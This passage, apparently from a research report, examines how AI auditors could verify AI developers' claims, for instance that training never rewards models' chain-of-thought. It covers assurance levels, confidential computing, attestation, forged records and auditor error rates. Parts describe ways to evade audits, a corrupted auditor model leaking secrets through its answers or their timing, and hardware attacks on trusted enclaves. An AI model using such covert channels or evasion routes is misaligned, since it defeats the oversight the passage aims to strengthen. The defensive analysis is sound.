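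Companies can give auditors partial access to sensitive material. OpenAI let Apollo Research inspect the internal reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited time and at a limited rate. If a company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues would have the auditor offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter approach, in which auditors would draw an adverse inference from a refusal without good reason, as financial auditors can, and disputes would go to arbitration.

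A policy group has the same four kinds: rules on conflicts of interest, a procedure for reviewing drafts, the messages its authors exchanged about those drafts, and the data and code behind its figures. At any of these organisations, an AI auditor that reads only files will miss part of the operational evidence. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor may need to attend meetings and talk casually with employees, and neither leaves many records.

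### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit report should make clear how much its conclusions depend on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Example of a conclusion it permits | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, its chains of thought, a few internal documents, the company's written statements | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
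| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, records of how the company allocates computing, decision records, staff interviews, past incidents | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and staff followed the release procedure for this model | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuing | All models including their weights, live monitoring, authority to examine any area of concern | No undeclared training run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring, or collusion among several parties |
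| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, short-notice site inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to a limit on computing, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; hardware compromised before delivery |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, with the higher levels costing several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but were uncertain about both dates.

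The recommended levels are poorly suited to checking the claim about written reasoning. At AAL-1, the evidence about training consists mostly of the company's own statements, so a developer that was sincerely wrong would pass. At AAL-2, auditors test samples and assume that the rest is similar, so they could miss an error confined to a few kinds of task, as Anthropic's was. Verifying that no reward code anywhere received the reasoning therefore requires something like AAL-3. An AI auditor could narrow the gap by reading all the reward code in the time a human team needs for a sample, but it would still need permission to do so.

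### METR's pilot with four developers

In early 2026, four large developers showed how much they would open to an outsider. METR, a research organisation that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI systems, studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March. People did the assessing, but an AI auditor would have to negotiate similar terms. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the process went as follows:

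1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. Questionnaires are one of METR's ways of collecting such information.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. It could have details removed or made anonymous.
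4. METR wrote a public report covering all four. The companies received a draft a week before publication, but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies had no veto, which was an advance on earlier agreements that had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. But any company could still leave the pilot without METR announcing its departure, until the company approved the use of its information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing detail highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this had affected some of its decisions, including which redactions it challenged.

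Silent exit is the most serious of these limits. If a company with an alarming private report can withdraw unnoticed, the public report will cover only the companies that chose to stay. Readers who see four companies listed can't tell whether a fifth withdrew. METR did publish these terms alongside its findings, which gives readers much of what Forethought wanted from an auditor's statement about its access.

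In the pilot, METR also wanted to know how far it could rely on the models' chains of thought. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes in its evidence statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such statements don't rule out an accident like Anthropic's.

Any questionnaire is limited to what the respondent knows and what somebody thought to ask. As part of a separate collaboration, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems. Someone in that position can follow up on something odd that no questionnaire mentions.

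### Positive and negative commitments

A training pipeline is the chain of programs that prepares data, runs the model, scores its attempts and updates it. A developer can commit that a particular pipeline obeys a rule (a positive commitment) or that no other pipeline breaks it (a negative commitment). Outsiders usually care about both, but an auditor has to check them in very different ways.

Software can do most of the checking for the positive commitment. The auditor and the company agree on a test, such as whether any input to the reward function contains text from the model's reasoning. They build the test into the pipeline, and the auditor receives a yes-or-no answer each week. Almost nothing confidential leaves the company, and secure hardware could prove that the pipeline ran the agreed test.

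Even many weeks of good answers cover only the pipeline that contains the test. To check the negative commitment, the auditor needs roaming access, which is permission to look through systems it chooses. If it works from the company's list of pipelines, it can't find one that the company left off.

The auditor also has to make repeat visits, because staff build new pipelines and somebody may route the real work around an old test, which would then keep producing good results for a pipeline nobody uses. On each visit, the auditor needs to confirm that the company's real training still goes through the tests and look for pipelines that need new tests.

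The timing of visits also affects what the auditor can catch. If the auditor comes every 13 weeks on known dates, a company can fit a ten-week breach between two visits. If the auditor instead has a 1 in 13 chance of arriving in any given week, the chance of missing the same breach is (12/13)¹⁰, or about 45%. Reliable logs improve the odds further, because the auditor can find a breach after it has ended.

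To be highly confident, an auditor must establish that nothing important is missing, a difficulty Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. Some important acts leave very small traces. For example, an employee can disable a safety feature with a simple change or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The paper's technical remedy is compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work the company has declared. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If declared jobs explain 95% of them, undeclared work cannot have used more than 3.6 million chip-hours, equal to 5,000 chips running all month.

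This limits the size of a secret training run, provided the auditor knows about all the chips. It does little to verify the claim about written reasoning. A simple reward program uses almost the same computing power whether or not it reads the reasoning, so the breach can occur in a run that the company has fully declared.

### Following one claim through the records

To test that claim, an auditor would probably start with the code. The auditor can trace what each reward function receives and run the function on transcripts with altered reasoning. But a code repository holds many versions, and engineers can change a program's behaviour through settings outside the code, so the auditor also has to find out which version and settings were actually used.

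A good job log records which version of the code started, when, on which machines, and with which settings and data. The auditor can match each training job to a version in the repository and ask about any job without a match. But the log may not show what the data contained. For example, an entry showing that the reward function received "transcript" doesn't show whether an earlier program had removed the reasoning from it. Jobs that staff started by hand may not appear in the log.

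The stored data can fill the first of these gaps if the company saved the inputs to its reward functions. An AI auditor can read millions of these inputs, where Redwood Research suggested reading 100. But many companies won't keep everything, because storage is expensive. If a program discarded example answers because of what their reasoning contained, the remaining examples may look ordinary, so the auditor needs the rejected ones or the filter itself. When the examples came from an earlier model or an outside supplier, that filter may have run years ago or at another company.

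Staff can explain what the files leave out, such as why a filter exists, who ran jobs by hand, and which old system still feeds data into a new one. They are much less useful for finding accidental faults, because an engineer who doesn't know about a fault will sincerely deny that it exists, and the person who wrote the code may have left. Interviews work best late in the audit, when the auditor can ask about a specific job that matches nothing in the repository.

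Together, these sources can support a strong conclusion about the training the auditor knows about. But none of them would show a training run on rented machines if the code and data were stored there and the staff said nothing. The best evidence of such a run might be an invoice from the company that rented out the machines.

### When the organisation prepares the records

So far the gaps have mostly been innocent. Forethought warns that the technical standard is much higher when an institution manipulates the data it hands over, perhaps with AI. Forging a convincing archive used to take a lot of work, because a false email has to agree with the replies, the calendar and the backups. Language models can do much of it. Auditors have several defences, and each catches a different kind of dishonesty.

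Outside data is hard to forge because somebody else holds it. An auditor can compare a developer's training records with invoices from cloud companies, or a manager's account of a contract with the supplier's copy. The auditor can also test whether a company's email archive is complete by collecting, say, 300 emails from its suppliers and looking for each one in the archive. If 1% of such emails were missing at random, the chance of finding all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But people who destroy evidence don't choose it at random, and this test would miss a dozen deleted messages between three colleagues because no supplier would have a copy.

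An organisation can also create its records in a way that exposes later changes, before anyone knows which records will matter. A common method uses a hash, a short code computed from a file. The company deposits the hash with an outsider on the day it creates the record. Years later, the auditor computes the hash again, and a different result shows that the file has changed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more demanding version, in which devices on the network cables capture evidence while AI servers work, and a checker repeats computations to see whether the results agree. Another technique would tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) notes that this would let an auditor tell whether the model in use is the one outsiders tested. All these methods expose later changes, but a hash can't show that the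 record was true when someone wrote it, or that the company deposited a hash for every record.

Surprise requests can help expose forged records because making a forgery consistent takes time. An auditor might ask at ten in the morning for every message about one randomly chosen training run, to be delivered by noon. An honest company with well-organised files can comply, but so can a dishonest one that prepared its whole archive in advance. Surprise therefore works better against hasty concealment than against a long-running plan. An honest company with messy files may miss the deadline, so the auditor should not treat delay alone as proof of guilt.

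Human informants can tell the auditor about things that no record shows. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for employees to report that the company has withheld something, and rewards for those who do. One employee who tells the auditor that the real discussion took place in a private chat group may help more than any amount of reading. An AI auditor would need a way to receive such reports, preferably outside the company's systems, because an auditor that reads all staff messages could also expose the informant. Tips can be mistaken or malicious, so the auditor should use them to decide where to look.

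Researchers could use Forethought's proposed detector of counterfeit environments to measure how well an auditor notices deception, but the result will depend heavily on the counterfeits used. An archive invented by a language model might be easy to recognise, because real archives are full of abandoned drafts, wrong attachments and petty arguments. A real archive with 40 messages removed and three rewritten would be far harder to recognise as counterfeit. A dishonest company is also more likely to produce this kind, since it already has a real archive to edit. A good score on invented archives would therefore be weak evidence that the auditor could catch edited ones.

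### The Horizon records

All these defences assume that a true record exists somewhere for the auditor to find. At the British Post Office, the official accounts were sometimes false from the moment the system created them. The Post Office began installing its Horizon accounting system in branches in about September 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that software errors sometimes produced losses or gains that didn't exist. Some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, had discovered this before the system went into use.

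In a hypothetical case, Horizon wrongly shows that a Post Office branch should hold £50,000 in cash, and a count finds £30,000. An AI auditor has to decide whether the £20,000 loss is real. It has the branch's complete, unaltered Horizon record. Every report on the branch agrees, because they all take their figures from Horizon. An auditor that trusted these reports would confirm the loss and perhaps help to convict an innocent person. If the Post Office had deposited a hash of the accounts every evening, that would only have made the false figure look more convincing.

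The Post Office's prosecutions in England and Wales between 2000 and 2013 worked in roughly this way. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The accused rarely had that evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of it. The Inquiry found that courts across the United Kingdom wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that the Post Office wrongly blamed many thousands for losses that never happened.

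An auditor could have done better by asking which evidence didn't depend on Horizon. Customers had receipts, banks had their own records of deposits, and the people who delivered cash had signed for it. An AI system could have added these up for thousands of branches far faster than a human investigator could for one. Testing Horizon by entering known transactions would have been less effective, because the errors appeared only occasionally. If an error affected one branch in 10,000 on a given day, 100 days of tests at one branch would have had about a 1% chance of encountering it.

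The people who ran the branches were the other independent source. The Inquiry found that they began to complain about false data almost as soon as the system arrived, and that the complaints grew louder over the years. Each complaint was easy to dismiss, since someone who had stolen money would also blame the computer. Together they were much stronger evidence, because hundreds of people who had never met described the same fault. About 555 of them eventually sued the Post Office, and the judge accepted their main arguments. An AI auditor could have compared all the complaints within the first few years, but only if its designers had counted letters from suspects as evidence.

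What the auditor must see also depends on the question it is asked. An auditor asked "Did this branch lose £20,000?" would go straight to the Horizon accounts, but one asked "Is Horizon reliable enough to prove a theft?" would need error reports, many of which were at Fujitsu. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* points out that the supplier controlled important technical evidence on which the prosecutions relied. The Inquiry had not published its other five volumes by July 2026, so its findings on Fujitsu's share of the blame are not final. But an auditor with every file the Post Office held would still have needed the right to search Fujitsu's files.

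## How an auditor could read secrets without revealing them

An auditor with the right to search Fujitsu's files would also have read its source code, its contracts with other customers and its employees' private messages. The auditor of any organisation has to see nearly everything to reach an answer, but the organisation wants outsiders to learn little beyond that answer. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe the same problem for countries, which may fear that proving they obey a treaty will make them less secure.

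Human auditors handle this conflict with contracts and professional secrecy. But people can't choose to forget what they have read, and someone who has studied one developer's training methods may work for a rival next year. An AI auditor can start every job from the same state and keep nothing from it afterward, provided that both sides can confirm this.

### Yao's millionaires

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without either revealing how much money they have. He showed that they can do this with cryptography alone. The general technique, secure multi-party computation, lets several parties compute an agreed function of their private data and learn nothing except the result.

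Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, illustrate the technique with two companies that want to know how many customer age groups they both target. Each company writes its groups as a row of ones and zeros, so targeting the youngest two of five groups gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. A circuit counts the places where both rows have a one. Company A encrypts the circuit and its own row and sends them to company B. B obtains the keys for its own row by a method that hides from A which keys it took. B then works through the encrypted circuit, and A supplies the key to the final count, without either company seeing the other's row.

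This works because somebody can write the question as a small circuit. Nobody knows how to do that for "Do these emails show that a manager hid a safety problem?" In principle the parties could run a whole language model under encryption, since a model is a very long calculation, but this is far too slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) with a model of 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, a finding of 500 tokens would take about 42 hours.

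Cryptography can still do small, exact parts of an auditor's work. The system in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) turns an AI agent's proposed action into numbers and scores them for risk while they remain encrypted. The scoring is a short calculation, but choosing numbers that preserve the difference between a risky action and a safe one is harder. An auditor would face the same difficulty with every email.

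### A model as the trusted third party

The millionaires wouldn't need cryptography if they both trusted a friend to compare their bank balances and keep the figures secret. Shumailov and colleagues at Google propose giving this role to a language model inside what they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME).

The formal setting is the same as in multi-party computation. Parties P₁ to Pₙ hold private data x₁ to xₙ and want the answer y = F(x₁, …, xₙ), where F is a function they have agreed on. The answer should be correct, and no party should learn more about another's data than the answer implies. In a TCME, a model computes F, and the parties agree on the model, its instructions, and the permitted inputs and outputs. For the millionaires, the inputs could be two whole numbers, and the only permitted outputs could be the words "first" and "second".

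In an audit, x₁ might be a developer's code and logs, and F might be the question of whether any reward function received the model's written reasoning. A regulator could add its own private data, such as an informant's list of suspicious training jobs, without revealing it to the developer. The paper's example is a regulator who wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted. The model reads the business's code and answers only yes or no.

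Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for trusting such a system:

- The model keeps no memory of what it reads, so nothing can leak from one use to the next.
- The parties fix in advance how information may flow in and out, and they can verify that the system follows those rules.
- The model is trustworthy and able to do the task well enough for everyone involved.

To show what fully meeting the conditions would take, the paper describes a hypothetical model built into a chip. The parties would X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to erase its memory. In January 2025, real systems met the conditions only partially.

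The paper compares TCMEs with multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the evidence. A developer could use one to show that the chip-hours in a sealed job log total less than an agreed limit.

| Method | Suitable questions | What the parties must trust | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
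| TCME | Loosely defined questions about documents, code or images | The model's ability and the environment around it | Running the model |
| Multi-party computation | An exact function of data held by several parties | Mathematical assumptions, or that certain parties won't collude | The size of the circuit |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An exact statement that one party wants to prove | That false statements cannot pass and that the proof reveals nothing else | The size of the circuit |

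Even when cryptography isn't needed, a language model can be a worse choice than an ordinary program. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check three-colourings of a thousand random networks, where linked points must have different colours. It was right 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct colourings. It did better at writing code for the same check. Current models are much stronger, but it still makes sense to have the model interpret documents and write programs, and to leave exact checks to the programs.

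### Trusted execution environments and attestation

The developer and the regulator also need to know that the machine is running the model and instructions they agreed on. For this they can use a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that runs fixed code on data that nobody outside, including the machine's owner, should be able to read. Attestation is a cryptographic proof that a particular program is what ran there. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how this works on current chips:

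1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. When the environment starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the environment holds in memory. A cloud company that inspects the memory sees only encrypted data.
3. The system computes a hash of each layer of software, from the basic firmware to the audit program, before that layer runs.
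4. A party that wants to check the machine sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs the hashes and this number together, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It sends its data only if they all match.

Duddu and He write the signed report as σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce), where the nonce is the random number and the chip signs with its secret key. They extend the formula to the model's weights, private inputs and answer. A regulator can then confirm that a specific model produced a specific answer from specific inputs, without seeing the inputs.

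A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. The parties therefore need software that anyone can rebuild from public source code into exactly the same file. If the machine's owner runs a different program, a single honest person can expose the substitution by rebuilding the original and finding that the hashes differ. The lowest layers of firmware are secret, so the parties have to trust the chip maker for those.

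Isolation does not stop a program from leaking secrets either. The hardware will run a program that publishes everything it reads, so the parties also have to control the program's output.

### The auditor in a box

*Auditor in a box* describes a working prototype from 2026 that puts these parts together. It runs an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download, in a trusted execution environment. An audit goes through five steps:

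1. The parties write a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the permitted outputs. Each step is either a program or an instruction to a named model. Both parties sign the steps and the order in which they run.
2. Each party checks the attestation and then sends its data, encrypted with a key that only the environment can use.
3. The environment decrypts the data and carries out the plan. Neither party sees the other's data or any intermediate result.
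4. An output filter checks the result. The filter can be an ordinary program with no AI in it, so if the plan allows only "yes" or "no", nothing longer can get out.
5. Each party receives the outputs that the plan assigns to it.

A plan can also restrict which questions may be asked. In one of the prototype's examples, an AI company wants to search a customer's chats for dangerous requests. Before the search runs, the model checks the company's search instruction against a published policy. A search for weapons advice would pass, but a search for the customer's political views would not.

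The post suggests using the box for a weekly check on whether a developer trains on its models' chains of thought. A plan might take the week's reward code, launch settings, job log and stored reward inputs. One program would match every job to its code, and another would search the reward inputs for passages copied from the models' reasoning. Exact matching would miss a summary of the reasoning, or a score that an earlier filter had computed from it, so the language model would read the code that prepares the inputs and look for places where it passes on such summaries or scores. The filter would release "yes" if any step found a breach and "no" otherwise.

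Before signing, the parties would have to settle difficult questions, such as whether a ten-minute test run counts as training. They would also need a rule for missing logs. If a missing log produces a "yes", a developer that only kept poor records could be accused of a breach, but if it produces a "no", a developer could pass by deleting the log.

The inputs are the weakest part of this arrangement, because the developer supplies them. Attestation can prove that the agreed program read certain files, but it can't prove that the files were genuine or that none were missing. Connecting the box directly to the developer's servers would make tampering harder. The box could also publish a hash of each file it read, so an inspector could check the hashes against the files on the servers during a return visit.

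### How much an answer can leak

An answer chosen from k possibilities can carry at most log₂ k bits of information. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most one bit, and one such answer a week releases at most 52 bits a year. A page of free text can carry far more. An English keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, so each character can carry up to log₂ 95, or about 6.57 bits. A page of 3,000 characters could carry about 19,700 bits, as much as 380 years of weekly yes-or-no answers. Ordinary English carries far less information per character, but a program smuggling out secrets could write in code.

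How much 52 bits can reveal depends on the secret. It is almost enough to reveal a random eight-character password. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains 8 trillion bits, so stealing it through the weekly answer would take about 150 billion years. The output filter sets the limit, so it holds even if somebody has taken control of the language model. The regulator may also learn much less than the limit allows. If each week's answer has a 98% chance of being "no", the regulator learns only about 0.14 bits from it on average.

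The limit restricts how much information gets out, but even a single bit can be valuable. Suppose a rival would pay to know whether the developer has started using a certain training method. A corrupted model could leak this by reporting a breach only if the developer has. The developer would later show that the report was false, but the rival would already know about the training method.

Repeated questions can also reveal a number that no single answer would. OpenAI, for example, keeps the scale of its reinforcement learning secret. If a regulator could ask each week whether the scale was above some figure, and choose the next figure after seeing the answer, ten answers would narrow the range of possibilities by a factor of 1,024. A fixed plan prevents this, since any change to the question needs both signatures. The parties should also add up the information released under all their plans,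 including appeals, since each appeal produces at least one more answer.

Timing can carry information too. If a corrupted program can choose the second within an hour at which the answer appears, its 3,600 choices can carry another 11.8 bits. Over a year, the total rises from 52 bits to about 666. Publishing the answer at a fixed time prevents this leak. In a related defence, Duddu and He pad short answers so that the model always generates the same number of tokens and the time it takes doesn't reveal the answer's length. Error messages can also leak information, because a program can cause an error on purpose. If the system can return "yes", "no" or an error message, each week's result can carry 1.58 bits.

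### What trials and measurements show

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first attempt at something close to this, in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on private data, worked with Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute. They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins for the secrets. Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The transfer and computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this.

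In a 2026 trial, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered confidential test questions in a trusted execution environment on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one evaluation with questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

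The trial also dealt with a problem that Yao's millionaires don't have, because each side had secret code as well as secret data. Under the design that Trask and colleagues describe, a party can hide parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list of basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data out. The other party can then approve code it hasn't read. An AI developer could use the same method to keep parts of its training code secret from a regulator.

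MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes several ways the trial fell short of this design. AVERI knowingly accepted some Google code that had been neither inspected nor checked against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly, because each build used private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation reports, so the evaluators had to trust Google to some extent. The trial is good evidence that organisations will put valuable secrets into such a system. It provides little evidence about whether an AI auditor can investigate a company, because it tested a model on prepared questions and used no internal records.

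Duddu and He tested a task closer to an auditor's work. They had models read private passages in a trusted execution environment and answer questions about them. Without further protection, hostile questions extracted sensitive details in 49% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Training the models to resist such questions, and having a second model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary, reduced the leakage rate to 5% or less.

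At a 5% leak rate, an auditor that answered 1,000 hostile questions in free text would leak something 50 times. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers used software that detected only names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. A description of a new training method might contain none of these. The result therefore supports letting the auditor answer in free text about material whose disclosure would be unfortunate, but limiting it to a short list of permitted answers about secrets that could do serious damage.

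The computing overhead is modest. In the same experiments, attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time, while checking an answer for leaks took 8.6 seconds and rewriting it took another 29.4. Citing Nvidia's measurements, Trask and colleagues put the overhead of the secure hardware below 5%. Inspecting a model's internal workings during a run adds more overhead. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report 33% to 38% in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, although their company sells the service that hosted the test.

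Model size is becoming less of an obstacle. In 2025 a prototype called *Attestable Audits* used only small models, partly because trusted execution environments did not support several graphics chips at once. In the test McCann-Sayles and Verma describe, a model of about 744 billion parameters ran on eight chips.

Searching an archive secretly is still slow. If the machine's owner can see which files the auditor opens, the owner can guess what the auditor suspects. Duddu and He prevent this by having the model read every record in the same order for every question. At about two seconds a record, an archive of 100,000 emails would take more than two days per question on one chip. Duddu and He consider the method impractical for larger databases. The delay matters less for an auditor that intends to read everything anyway, because it can ask many questions about each record in a single pass.

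### Flaws in the hardware

All of this depends on the keys inside the chips staying secret, and researchers have extracted such keys more than once. SecurityWeek reports that a team from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology broke the protection on Intel and AMD processors with an attack called TEE.fail, which requires physical access to the machine. The attack can also yield keys that let someone run AI programs outside the protected environment of Nvidia's chips while making them appear to run inside it. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

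Who owns the machine therefore matters a great deal. A developer that houses it could forge an attestation and report "no breach" from a program that never ran, while a regulator that houses it could read the developer's secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both sides help to build, inspect and guard, which may be worth the expense for a treaty between rival countries. For a company and its domestic regulator, a cloud provider that neither controls may be enough. In the 2026 trial, however, Google both provided the cloud and owned the tested model.

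Guards and locked doors don't stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind attestation on AMD's first generation of processors with this type of protection. The parties can reject chips with known flaws, but the remaining chips may have flaws that nobody has published, so the parties should also limit what a single failure can expose, for example by sending the box one week's records at a time.

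### The price of a short answer

Even with perfect hardware, the parties would still depend on the model's judgement. A cryptographic proof rests on a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard, but Shumailov and colleagues call the guarantees of a TCME "heuristic" because human language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that a model has computed exactly the function the parties intended. The model's answer could be wrong even though the output filter can guarantee that only one bit leaves the box.

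Agreeing on the plan is likely to cost more than running it. In the 2026 trial, most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. An audit plan would need more negotiation, since each side will worry about how the model might interpret an instruction when it encounters unfamiliar files. The trials suggest a partial solution, in which each side supplies fake data in the same format as the real data so the other can test its code. A developer could provide invented reward code, some of it faulty, and both sides could see which faults the plan catches. Reusing a plan also spreads the negotiation time over more audits. If a plan takes 200 hours to negotiate and runs every week for a year, that is about four hours per audit.

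A yes-or-no answer also leaves out most of what an auditor finds. Anthropic's two accidents with written reasoning, one large and one tiny, would both have produced a "yes", as would a deliberate breach. A regulator that can't tell these cases apart may overreact to the small accident or eventually ignore "yes" answers.

The parties can recover some of the detail by agreeing on a longer list of answers. Choosing one of four grades of severity takes two bits, and choosing one of 16 areas of training takes another four. A weekly report with both would release at most 312 bits a year, far less than one page of text. The list could also include the statement about access that Forethought wants from an auditor, reduced to a few standard sentences such as "Some job logs were missing". But a list can't describe a problem that nobody expected. To report one, the auditor needs to write freely, and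 the developer will want to read the text before anyone else, as the companies in METR's pilot did. The developer could then use its right to protect secrets to remove embarrassing findings.

The right length also depends on who receives the answer. A company's board is already entitled to know the company's secrets, so an auditor of top management can give it a full report and needs to withhold little more than employees' personal information. A policy group might accept a public report on its research methods but allow only a yes or no on whether an undisclosed donor paid for a paper. Two rival AI developers checking each other's promises have the most to lose from a leak, so they may have to limit the auditor's answers to a few bits of information a week.

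## How often an AI auditor is right, and how that could be measured

Running an AI auditor on a sealed machine can protect a developer's secrets, but the auditor can still give the wrong answer, so both the developer and the regulator need to know its error rates before they rely on it.

### False alarms, misses and calibration

An AI auditor's false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it reports, and its miss rate is the share of real violations it overlooks. Either rate is easy to reduce to zero if the other is ignored, because the auditor can avoid all misses by reporting every case, or all false alarms by reporting none.

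Someone who receives a finding usually wants to know how likely it is to be true. That depends on the auditor's error rates and on the base rate, which is how common violations are among the cases examined.

An auditor is well calibrated if about 80% of the findings it calls 80% likely turn out to be true. A regulator can then decide how confident the auditor must be before it takes each kind of action. It might ask a company for more documents at 30% but want far more certainty before imposing a fine.

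### When violations are rare

Suppose an AI auditor examines 100,000 decisions a company made in a year, 20 of which broke a rule. The auditor finds 95% of the violations, which is 19. The number of compliant decisions it wrongly flags depends on its false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True findings | Share of findings that are true | Review time at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
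| 1% | About 1,000 | 19 | 2% | 1,020 hours |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 19 | 16% | 120 hours |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 19 | 66% | 30 hours |

An auditor that reviews 100,000 decisions with a 1% false-alarm rate judges 99% of the innocent ones correctly, but 98% of its accusations are false. People would have to check every finding before anyone acted on it, which would take one person more than half a year. That is far less than the 55 or so years it would take to read every decision at the same pace. A 1% rate is therefore low enough for a tool that shows human auditors where to look, but much too high for one whose reports go straight to a regulator.

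At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, one person could check all the findings in a week, but a third of them would still be false. For 99% of findings to be true, the rate would have to be about 1 in 500,000. Until then, people have to check the findings, and they can make mistakes too. A reviewer who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a row may also dismiss the real problem that comes next. Reviewers can also trust the machine too much. In an experiment with 71 people testing AI shopping assistants for faults, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) found that help from AI agents broadened their search and made their attacks succeed more often, but also made them rely more on assessments the AI had written. One precaution is to have reviewers judge some files before they see the auditor's conclusion.

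More of the same auditor's findings would be true at a corrupt company. If 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions broke the rule, the auditor, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would produce about 1,900 true findings and 980 false ones, so 66% would be true. In a laboratory test where half the files contain violations, 99% would be true. An auditor that learned from such a test to call its findings "99% likely" would be badly miscalibrated at the honest company, where only 2% of them would be true.

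Rare violations cause the most trouble for an auditor that may release only "yes" or "no". Suppose it answers "yes" whenever it finds a violation anywhere in 100,000 decisions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per decision, a company with no violations would get a "no" in only about one in 22,000 audits. To keep the risk of a false "yes" below 5%, the false-alarm rate would have to be under about 1 in 2 million. The parties could instead limit the question to 500 decisions, for which 0.01% is just low enough, or let a trusted person check the alarms inside the sealed environment, which would reduce secrecy somewhat.

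### Tests on financial statements

Researchers have measured AI on audit work mostly with financial statements, which are public and follow known rules. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models could tell consistent accounts from inconsistent ones, using the annual accounts of 43 large American companies. Panda kept a clean copy of each and made faulty copies by changing one number, usually by 0.5% to 20%, so that, for example, net income in one statement no longer matched net income in another. Fourteen models then judged the 43 clean sets and 62 faulty ones, with a checklist of relationships to verify.

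Eleven of the fourteen models found more than 90% of the planted errors. But nine of the fourteen flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts, and seven of those flagged every set of accounts they were given, so their answers did not distinguish accounts with errors from clean ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors without a false alarm.

In most of the false alarms that Panda examined, the model did the arithmetic correctly but treated simplified accounts as complete. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added up cash, inventory and money owed by customers, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The difference consisted of assets that the simplified accounts didn't list. This kind of mistake accounted for 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms. The checklist may have encouraged it by presenting simplified sums as if they were complete, so the same models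 might do better with different instructions. An auditor reading a company's archive would constantly risk the same mistake, because some records are always missing for innocent reasons.

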